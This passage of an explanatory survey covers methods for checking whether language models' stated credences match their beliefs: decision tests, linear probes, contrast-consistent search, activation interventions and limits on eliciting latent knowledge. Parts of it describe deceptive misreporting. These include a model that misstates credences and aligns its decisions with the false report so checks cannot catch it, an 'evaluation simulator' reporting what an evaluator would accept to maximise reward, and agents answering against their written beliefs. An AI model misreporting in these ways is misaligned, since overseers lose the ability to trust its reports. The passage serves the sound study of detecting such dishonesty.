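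Freedman and Toni compared models' choices with their stated reasons instead of their stated credences. The models chose, for example, between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients take them. The attribute that a model named as most important matched the one inferred from its choices only 61% of the time.

Some of the disagreements occurred when the top two attributes had similar influence. The stated and inferred attributes differed in 42% of cases in the quarter where the top two were closest in influence, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. At least some of the remaining mismatches reflected a real difference in how much the two attributes affected the model's choice. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the stated and inferred attributes differed and removed one of them from the prompt. Removing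 the inferred attribute changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the stated one.

This result is compatible with a good fit between credences and decisions. A model might accurately report a high credence that a patient has kidney disease, and act on it, but be wrong about which symptom raised that credence. Validating a model's credences therefore doesn't show that its explanations are accurate.

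*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct conflict between stated beliefs and decisions. It studies agents that gather evidence over many turns and decide when to answer. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. After lifting cups 1 and 3 without finding it, the agent should write that cups 2 and 4 remain possible, then lift another cup. The three models tested, all small open models that can read images, instead guessed a final answer on 3 to 68% of the turns when the evidence was insufficient and the beliefs they had written still included several possibilities.

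Noise between separate conversations can't explain this gap, because each model wrote its belief immediately before the action. Preferences might explain it, since an agent that dislikes taking further steps could believe that two cups are possible and still prefer a guess with a 50% chance of success. The models disobeyed the prompt, which told them to answer only once the evidence identified the answer, but that doesn't show that they believed something other than what they wrote.

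Sin and colleagues then trained the models to take good actions, using a reward based on the exact probabilities, which the simulator can calculate. The reward ignored the belief line. After training, the models answered on only 0.1 to 2.2% of such turns. Their belief lines did not become consistently more accurate, and on one set of visual puzzles they became less accurate. Training can therefore strengthen the link between a model's reports and its actions without improving the beliefs it reports.

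Rewarding accurate belief lines as well had a surprising effect on one of the models, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. The table covers a set of games that included Minesweeper and shows how often the model gave a final answer when its belief line named only one possibility.

| Training reward | Evidence allows one answer | Evidence allows several |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and belief lines | 98% | 95% |
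| Actions only | 83% | 44% |

The model trained with both rewards nearly always acted on its belief line, even when the line was wrong. The model trained with only the reward for actions made decisions that distinguished between strong and weak evidence when its belief line did not. Under the sufficiency test, this means the second model's decisions used information missing from its reports. The second model was also about as accurate on these games and more accurate on a set of simulated kitchen tasks (55.5% compared with 45.8%). A model can therefore fail a sufficiency test because its decisions are better than its reports, and training it to act on its reports could make it less accurate.

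### How models and tasks affect the result

These studies probably disagree partly because they tested different models. Smolin and Wilder found that the fit between beliefs and decisions improves with capability, and the largest gaps come from weaker models. The agents that answered too early had 4 or 8 billion parameters. The models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, which often passed on questions despite high stated confidence, had at most 7 billion. Capability also seems to matter for the reasons models state. In Freedman and Toni's study, GPT-5-mini named the inferred attribute in 62 to 85% of cases, depending on the subject and the amount of reasoning, compared with 42 to 66% for the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3.

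Fine-tuning on narrow tasks matters as well as size. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions, chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models fine-tuned on narrow tasks typically did so often, including on questions about introspection and AI safety. Researchers often use such models to study unusual behaviour under controlled conditions. If one fails a test of whether its beliefs and actions match, the cause may be its fine-tuning rather than the readout, so it is worth running the same test on the original model.

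In the studies by Yamin's and Smolin's teams, the prompt contained all the information and the model made a single decision. An agent that gathers evidence must also read each observation correctly, keep track of what it has ruled out and decide when to stop. Smolin and Wilder call multi-step decisions an important subject for future work. None of these studies shows how closely the most capable models follow their stated beliefs in a long task, and a good result on single decisions is weak evidence about that.

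### Using decisions to check an update

The same methods can test a change in credence, such as the rise from 60% to 75% in the interest-rate example. This requires a decision whose threshold lies between the two numbers. A bet that gains one point if the bank cuts and loses two if it doesn't has a threshold of 2/3, as in the answer-or-pass format. It loses 0.20 points on average at a credence of 60% and gains 0.25 at 75%.

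The researcher offers this bet in two sets of new conversations, one with only the question and the other with the question and the page of reasoning. If the update is real and the model acts to earn points, it should mostly decline the bet in the first set and mostly accept it in the second. Comparing several thresholds would show roughly how far the model's willingness to bet has moved. A reluctance to gamble raises the threshold in both sets, so it affects the size of the change less than it affects either result alone.

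This check helps detect when a model's stated credences become more extreme after it reasons but its beliefs stay the same. If the stated credence rises by 15 points and the model's choices don't change at any threshold, probably only the reported number has changed. The credence and betting conversations must contain the same reasoning text, because Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment showed that different passages of reasoning lead to different credences and decisions.

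### What agreement can't rule out

Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to not disproving the stated belief than to proving that the model holds it. A pass also applies only to the kinds of cases tested.

The two conditions cannot detect a consistently distorted scale. Suppose a model consistently shrinks its credences towards 50%, so that it reports 60% when it believes 80% and 40% when it believes 20%. Each reported number still corresponds to exactly one belief, so the decision adds no information about the outcome beyond the report. The model's choices also shift steadily as the reported number rises. It therefore meets both conditions, although most of its reports misstate its beliefs. If it acts only when its belief exceeds 80%, the researcher will conclude that it acts above 60% and will attribute the difference to its preferences.

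Decisions with stated thresholds can expose a gap between the credence a model reports and the one it holds. Suppose the prompt tells the model to act only if its credence is above 70%. A model that holds a credence of 80% but reports 60% will act even though its report implies that it shouldn't. A researcher can detect this mismatch only if the model follows the instruction and bases its decision on the credence it actually holds.

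A model that deliberately misreports its credences could avoid detection by making its decisions match its reports. If it believed a claim was 80% likely, reported 60% and made every decision in the test as though the chance were 60%, its answers would be identical to those of a model that sincerely believed 60%. Using many different decisions makes this harder, because the model has to recognise each one as relevant and adjust it by the right amount. But comparing reports with decisions cannot detect a model that does this successfully.

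## Comparing stated credences with internal activations

If a model misreports a credence and makes its decisions consistent with the misreport, its outputs won't reveal the false report. Its activations might, because the network may still compute the credence it doesn't report. Outside researchers can usually examine activations only in open models, since companies rarely give access to the internals of closed ones.

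### What a linear probe measures

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns such a list into a probability:

log odds = (weight 1 × activation 1) + (weight 2 × activation 2) + … + constant

If two activations are 0.8 and −0.5, their weights are 2 and 1, and the constant is 0, then the log odds are 2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.1, which is a probability of 75%. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far the model's activations lie along it.

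A researcher finds the probe's weights by running the model on claims labelled true or false, recording the activations, and adjusting the weights until the probe's probabilities fit the labels. The model itself doesn't change. The researcher then tests the probe on new claims, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels on a small set of claims.

The labels used to train a probe come from the experimenter, so they bring back the outside reference that self-report was meant to avoid. If the model is wrong about 20% of the claims, a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would match only 80% of the labels, and training would select any other direction that matched 85%. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out that there is no well-defined way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what people think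 it knows. Using the model's own answers as labels doesn't help, because the probe would then learn to predict the report it is supposed to check.

Nobody has labels for next year's interest rates, so the researcher has to train the probe on settled questions and hope that the same direction works for open ones.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels by looking for a direction that satisfies the negation rule. For each question, the researcher writes one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and records the activations for both. The researcher then subtracts the average activations of all the Yes texts from those of each Yes text, and does the same for the No texts, so that the probe can't simply detect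 the last word.

The probe gives each text a probability of being true. Training makes the sum of two terms as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

consistency term = (P(Yes text) + P(No text) − 1)²

confidence term = (the smaller of P(Yes text) and P(No text))²

If the probe assigns a probability of 0.8 to Yes and 0.3 to No, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.09. The credence in Yes is the average of 0.8 and 1 − 0.3, or 0.75. Without the confidence term, a probe that always gave 50% would have zero loss.

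The confidence term makes CCS a poor measure of degrees of belief. If a model's credence in a rate cut is 0.60, a probe that gives 0.60 and 0.40 has a loss of 0.16, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss near zero. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy, which requires some known answers, though they describe a way to avoid this in principle.

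CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted to remove any preference for one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS still reached 83.8% on that model, which suggested that a probe could find the right answer when the output was wrong.

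Farquhar and colleagues then proved that a probe can minimize both terms without detecting truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe could give the Yes text probability 1 and the No text probability 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Its loss would be zero, the same as for a perfect detector of truth.

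The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested what training finds. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones dropped to chance, and many of them detected the added word perfectly. In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. (They might only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the text, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.)

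Mistaking Alice's opinion for the model's is the more serious problem for measuring beliefs. A model that predicts human writing probably represents what many different people believe, so even a loss that enforces more rules of probability might pick out someone else's beliefs instead of the model's own.

### What newer work found about truth directions

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give a possible explanation of why a truth direction would form. They trained a very small model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements. The model first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next. A direction that forms this way could track how reliable the surrounding text is as well as what the model believes.

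The negation rule contributed little to CCS's accuracy in one study. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term of the CCS loss in turn on five datasets where the method works well. Probes trained with only the confidence term were 81 to 100% accurate on average, compared with 60 to 70% for those trained with only the consistency term, which encodes the negation rule. The confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. Truth is often one of these, because the paired texts differ in little else.

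Schouten and Bloem replaced CCS with a calculation that ranks all the directions along which paired texts differ consistently. On a test of everyday cause and effect, the top direction tracked whether an event was pleasant or unpleasant. The second probably tracked truth, since it predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. Their method can show that a dataset contains several candidate directions, but a researcher still needs examples or labels to tell what each one tracks.

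Probes trained with labels have also improved. Herrmann and Levinstein found that such a probe failed on negated sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that this failure depends on the layer. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on simple affirmative statements classified similar statements almost perfectly, but in layers 4 to 10 they misclassified almost all negated statements. Probes in the middle layers classified both kinds well.

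How well a probe generalizes also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes carried over to negated statements on none of six topics for Llama-2-7B, but on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Generalizing across tasks is harder. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found widespread failures in three models with at most 8 billion parameters. A probe that works on facts about cities may therefore not work on economic forecasts, so the researcher has to test it on forecasts that have already resolved.

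*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that probes detected errors that stated confidence missed. In the models tested, stated confidence worked more like a yes-or-no check of whether the output looked plausible. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a study by Miao and Ungar in which the activation direction that predicted accuracy was almost at right angles to the direction behind stated confidence. Moving the activations along one direction would hardly change their position along the other, so the model seems to compute the two quantities largely separately.

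### A probe for forecasts

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for the interest-rate example in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting, whose developer took part in the research. The model answered open-ended questions about news events and stated how confident it was. A probe used the model's activations to estimate whether each answer would prove correct.

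When the model stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right only 70% of the time, and at about 75% it was right 44% of the time. The probe's average calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. But both separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, with an AUC of 0.76. The probe was trained on the outcomes of thousands of forecasts, while the stated confidences were uncorrected. Fitting a calibration curve to the stated confidences with the same outcomes might have closed most of the gap in calibration error. In a model trained to state calibrated confidence, stated confidence with a correction of this kind had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe on mathematics problems.

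A better-calibrated probe isn't necessarily closer to the model's belief, because that belief may itself be overconfident. For GLM-4.5-Air, a model without special training in forecasting, the probe also separated right from wrong answers better than the stated confidence did (0.78 compared with 0.69). This result is more informative because it shows that the activations contained information about accuracy that the stated confidence left out.

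Sarfati and colleagues also removed news articles from the prompt one at a time, or added a misleading one, and measured how the probe's output and the stated probability changed. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases, and the sizes of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.57. This is some evidence that the stated updates correspond to changes inside the network. The probe also moved in cases where the written reasoning stayed the same, which is why they call it a "lie detector". The stated probability changed in those cases too, so the written reasoning was incomplete but the reported number wasn't a lie.

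Removing an article changed the average of three stated probabilities by more than 5 points in 460 of 1,303 cases. Some of these changes may be noise. If single answers had a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, that many changes would occur even if the articles made no difference.

A researcher can also probe the model's activations before it reasons. Probes at the end of the prompt had an AUC of about 0.76, so a researcher could get a prior and a posterior from one run without asking the model for either. Each probe has to be calibrated on known outcomes at its own position in the text, or a difference in scale between the two probes will look like an update.

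### Decoding a prior and a posterior

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Bayes' rule inside a model. The model had to recommend flights to a user whose preferences it didn't know. In each of five rounds, it chose among three flights that differed in departure time, duration, stops and price, then learned which one the user preferred. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly computed the correct beliefs about the user after each round.

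The researchers compared three versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters: the original, one fine-tuned on the Bayesian program's recommendations, and one fine-tuned on the users' actual choices. The prior was the belief after four rounds, and the posterior was the belief after five. They used the size of the change in belief from one round to the next as a substitute for the likelihood. The table gives the best results across layers. A divergence of 0 means the decoded belief is identical to the program's.

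| Measure | Fine-tuned on Bayesian recommendations | Fine-tuned on users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that match the program | 84% | 69% |
| Divergence of the decoded prior | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Divergence of the decoded posterior | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of the decoded change with the program's | 0.59 | 0.53 |

These quantities became readable in the middle layers, from about layer 15. The original model showed almost no sign of them, and its recommendations were close to chance. The probes are therefore unlikely to have computed the answers themselves, because the same probes would then have succeeded on the original model too.

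The labels were again the correct beliefs, not the model's own, so a divergence of 0.40 could mean that a model holds the correct belief in a form that a linear probe reads poorly, or that it holds a different belief. The study also did not calculate the posterior implied by a model's decoded prior and likelihood, as the Bayes check does with stated credences.

Tsvilodub and colleagues say they can't tell from the probes whether a decoded belief plays any causal role in the model's recommendations. A model might compute the correct belief and then choose a flight without using it.

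### Changing the activations

An intervention tests this directly by changing the activations that seem to encode a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein describe such a test in their umbrella example.

Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations from 500 examples in which the user clearly had a particular preference, such as for short flights. They mixed this average in equal parts with the model's activations in a new conversation. If the model uses its belief about the user's preference, its recommendation should change when the new preference favours a different flight and otherwise stay the same. They scored the two kinds of cases separately and averaged the scores, so a model that never changed its answer would score 0.50.

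The model fine-tuned on Bayesian recommendations scored 0.77, and the one fine-tuned on users' choices scored 0.52. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The intervention worked only in layers near where the belief became readable. In later layers the probe could still decode the belief, but changing it no longer affected the recommendation, so a successful probe is not evidence that the model uses the belief. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found the reverse case, a direction that influenced a model's output but was an unreliable guide to truth.

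The score of 0.52 may understate how much the model trained on users' choices uses its beliefs, because Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the layers and tokens that worked best for the Bayesian model. However, a separate calculation supports their conclusion. When they put each model's decoded beliefs into the program's formula for choosing a flight, agreement with the program's recommendations rose from 69% to 78% for the model trained on users' choices, but only from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian model. The model trained on users' choices evidently encoded information that its recommendations didn't reflect.

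For the interest-rate forecast, a researcher could shift the activations along a probe's direction, then ask the model for its credence, offer it bets and ask it about related events such as bond yields. If all three responses change together, the direction probably encodes a belief about interest rates. If only the stated credence changes, the direction may encode just the number the model is about to report.

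### Why feedback on answers can't guarantee honesty

Developers might hope to avoid probes by training models to report their beliefs. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) examine whether feedback on a model's answers can train it to do this when the questions concern facts the developers can't observe.

Under one definition, an answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability given its information. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report gives an honest answer that isn't truthful. For a sufficiently capable model with enough information, honest answers are also truthful, because its best guess is always correct. Rewarding true answers therefore seems a natural way to produce honesty.

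An evaluator can reward only answers that it judges to be true. Suppose developers train a model to say whether computer code is correct, and an engineer labels every training example correctly. The model would earn full reward either by reporting its own best guess or by predicting what the engineer would conclude. The two strategies give different answers only when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call a model that predicts the evaluator's verdict an evaluation simulator.

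Their proof assumes that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, that every question refers clearly to one of these variables, and that the model isn't mistaken about what it observes. It also assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training procedure doesn't favor any one of the models that perform equally well in training. Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. If the evaluator also makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally will be an evaluation simulator.

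With perfect training feedback, the result shows that dishonesty is possible but not how likely it is. Real training procedures favour some solutions over others, and nobody has shown whether they favour honest ones. The proof also doesn't cover feedback based on a model's activations, which Friedl and colleagues leave to future work, or models whose concepts differ from ours.

Honesty in this sense only requires a model to report its best guess, so a model that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer honestly by saying Yes. Stated probabilities have a similar problem. Suppose developers reward credences with the Brier score and use an evaluator's verdicts as the outcomes. If the verdicts are always right, a claim is as likely to be accepted as it is to be true, so reporting either probability earns the same reward. But on a contested claim, the model might have a credence of 0.30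 and expect the evaluator to accept the claim with a probability of 0.75. It could then report 0.75 to maximize its expected reward.

### Measuring beliefs when reports may be false

Calibration on known answers can't detect such a model, because truth and the evaluator's verdict agree on those questions. The model's reports may also be stable and coherent, since a sensible evaluator's verdicts are fairly coherent. The risk is smaller for forecasts, which events eventually settle, than for contested claims, where the evaluator's opinion may be the only feedback the model received.

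A probe has the same weakness if its labels come from easy questions. On those questions, "true" and "the evaluator would accept this" give identical labels, so the probe could learn either. Researchers can separate the two by testing the probe on claims they know to be false but a typical evaluator would accept, such as the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, or the claim that code with carefully hidden faults is correct. A probe that detects belief should give these claims a low probability if the model has learned that they are false. This test works only where the researcher knows more than the imagined evaluator, so it can't cover questions whose answers no one knows.

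The researcher can also train a copy of the model to misreport, for example by stating every economic forecast 20 points too low, and then apply the original model's probe to both models. If the copy's stated credences are 20 points lower but the probe's readings are the same, the probe detects something other than the number the model is about to state. If the readings fall too, either the training changed the belief or the probe detects only the number about to be stated. A model that learned to misreport by accident might hide its belief differently, so a probe that passes this test may still fail on such a model.

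With an ordinary model, a single gap between a probe's estimate of 55% and a stated credence of 75% means little, because either scale may be distorted and both readings are noisy. The researcher should calibrate both scales on the same questions with known answers, average repeated readings, and then look for patterns across many claims.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|
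| The probe and the report agree | Both reflect the belief, or both reflect what an evaluator would accept | Claims that most people get wrong |
| They rank claims alike, but one is more extreme | One of the scales is distorted | Decisions with stated thresholds |
| They rank claims differently | They measure different things, or one is very noisy | Repeated readings, then a test of which predicts decisions better |
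| Evidence moves only the probe | The model doesn't report its update, or the probe reacts to the topic or tone | Irrelevant text with a similar tone |
| Evidence moves only the report | Only the stated number changed, or the probe misses the belief | Bets with thresholds between the old and new credences |

Disagreement between a model's stated credence and a probe's doesn't by itself show that the model is lying. The model that Tsvilodub and colleagues trained on users' choices encoded better information than its recommendations reflected, and nothing suggests that it was hiding anything. The case for misreporting is much stronger if the probe's credence also guides the model's other behaviour, an intervention confirms this, and the stated credence differs from the probe's mainly on questions where a false answer would earn approval.
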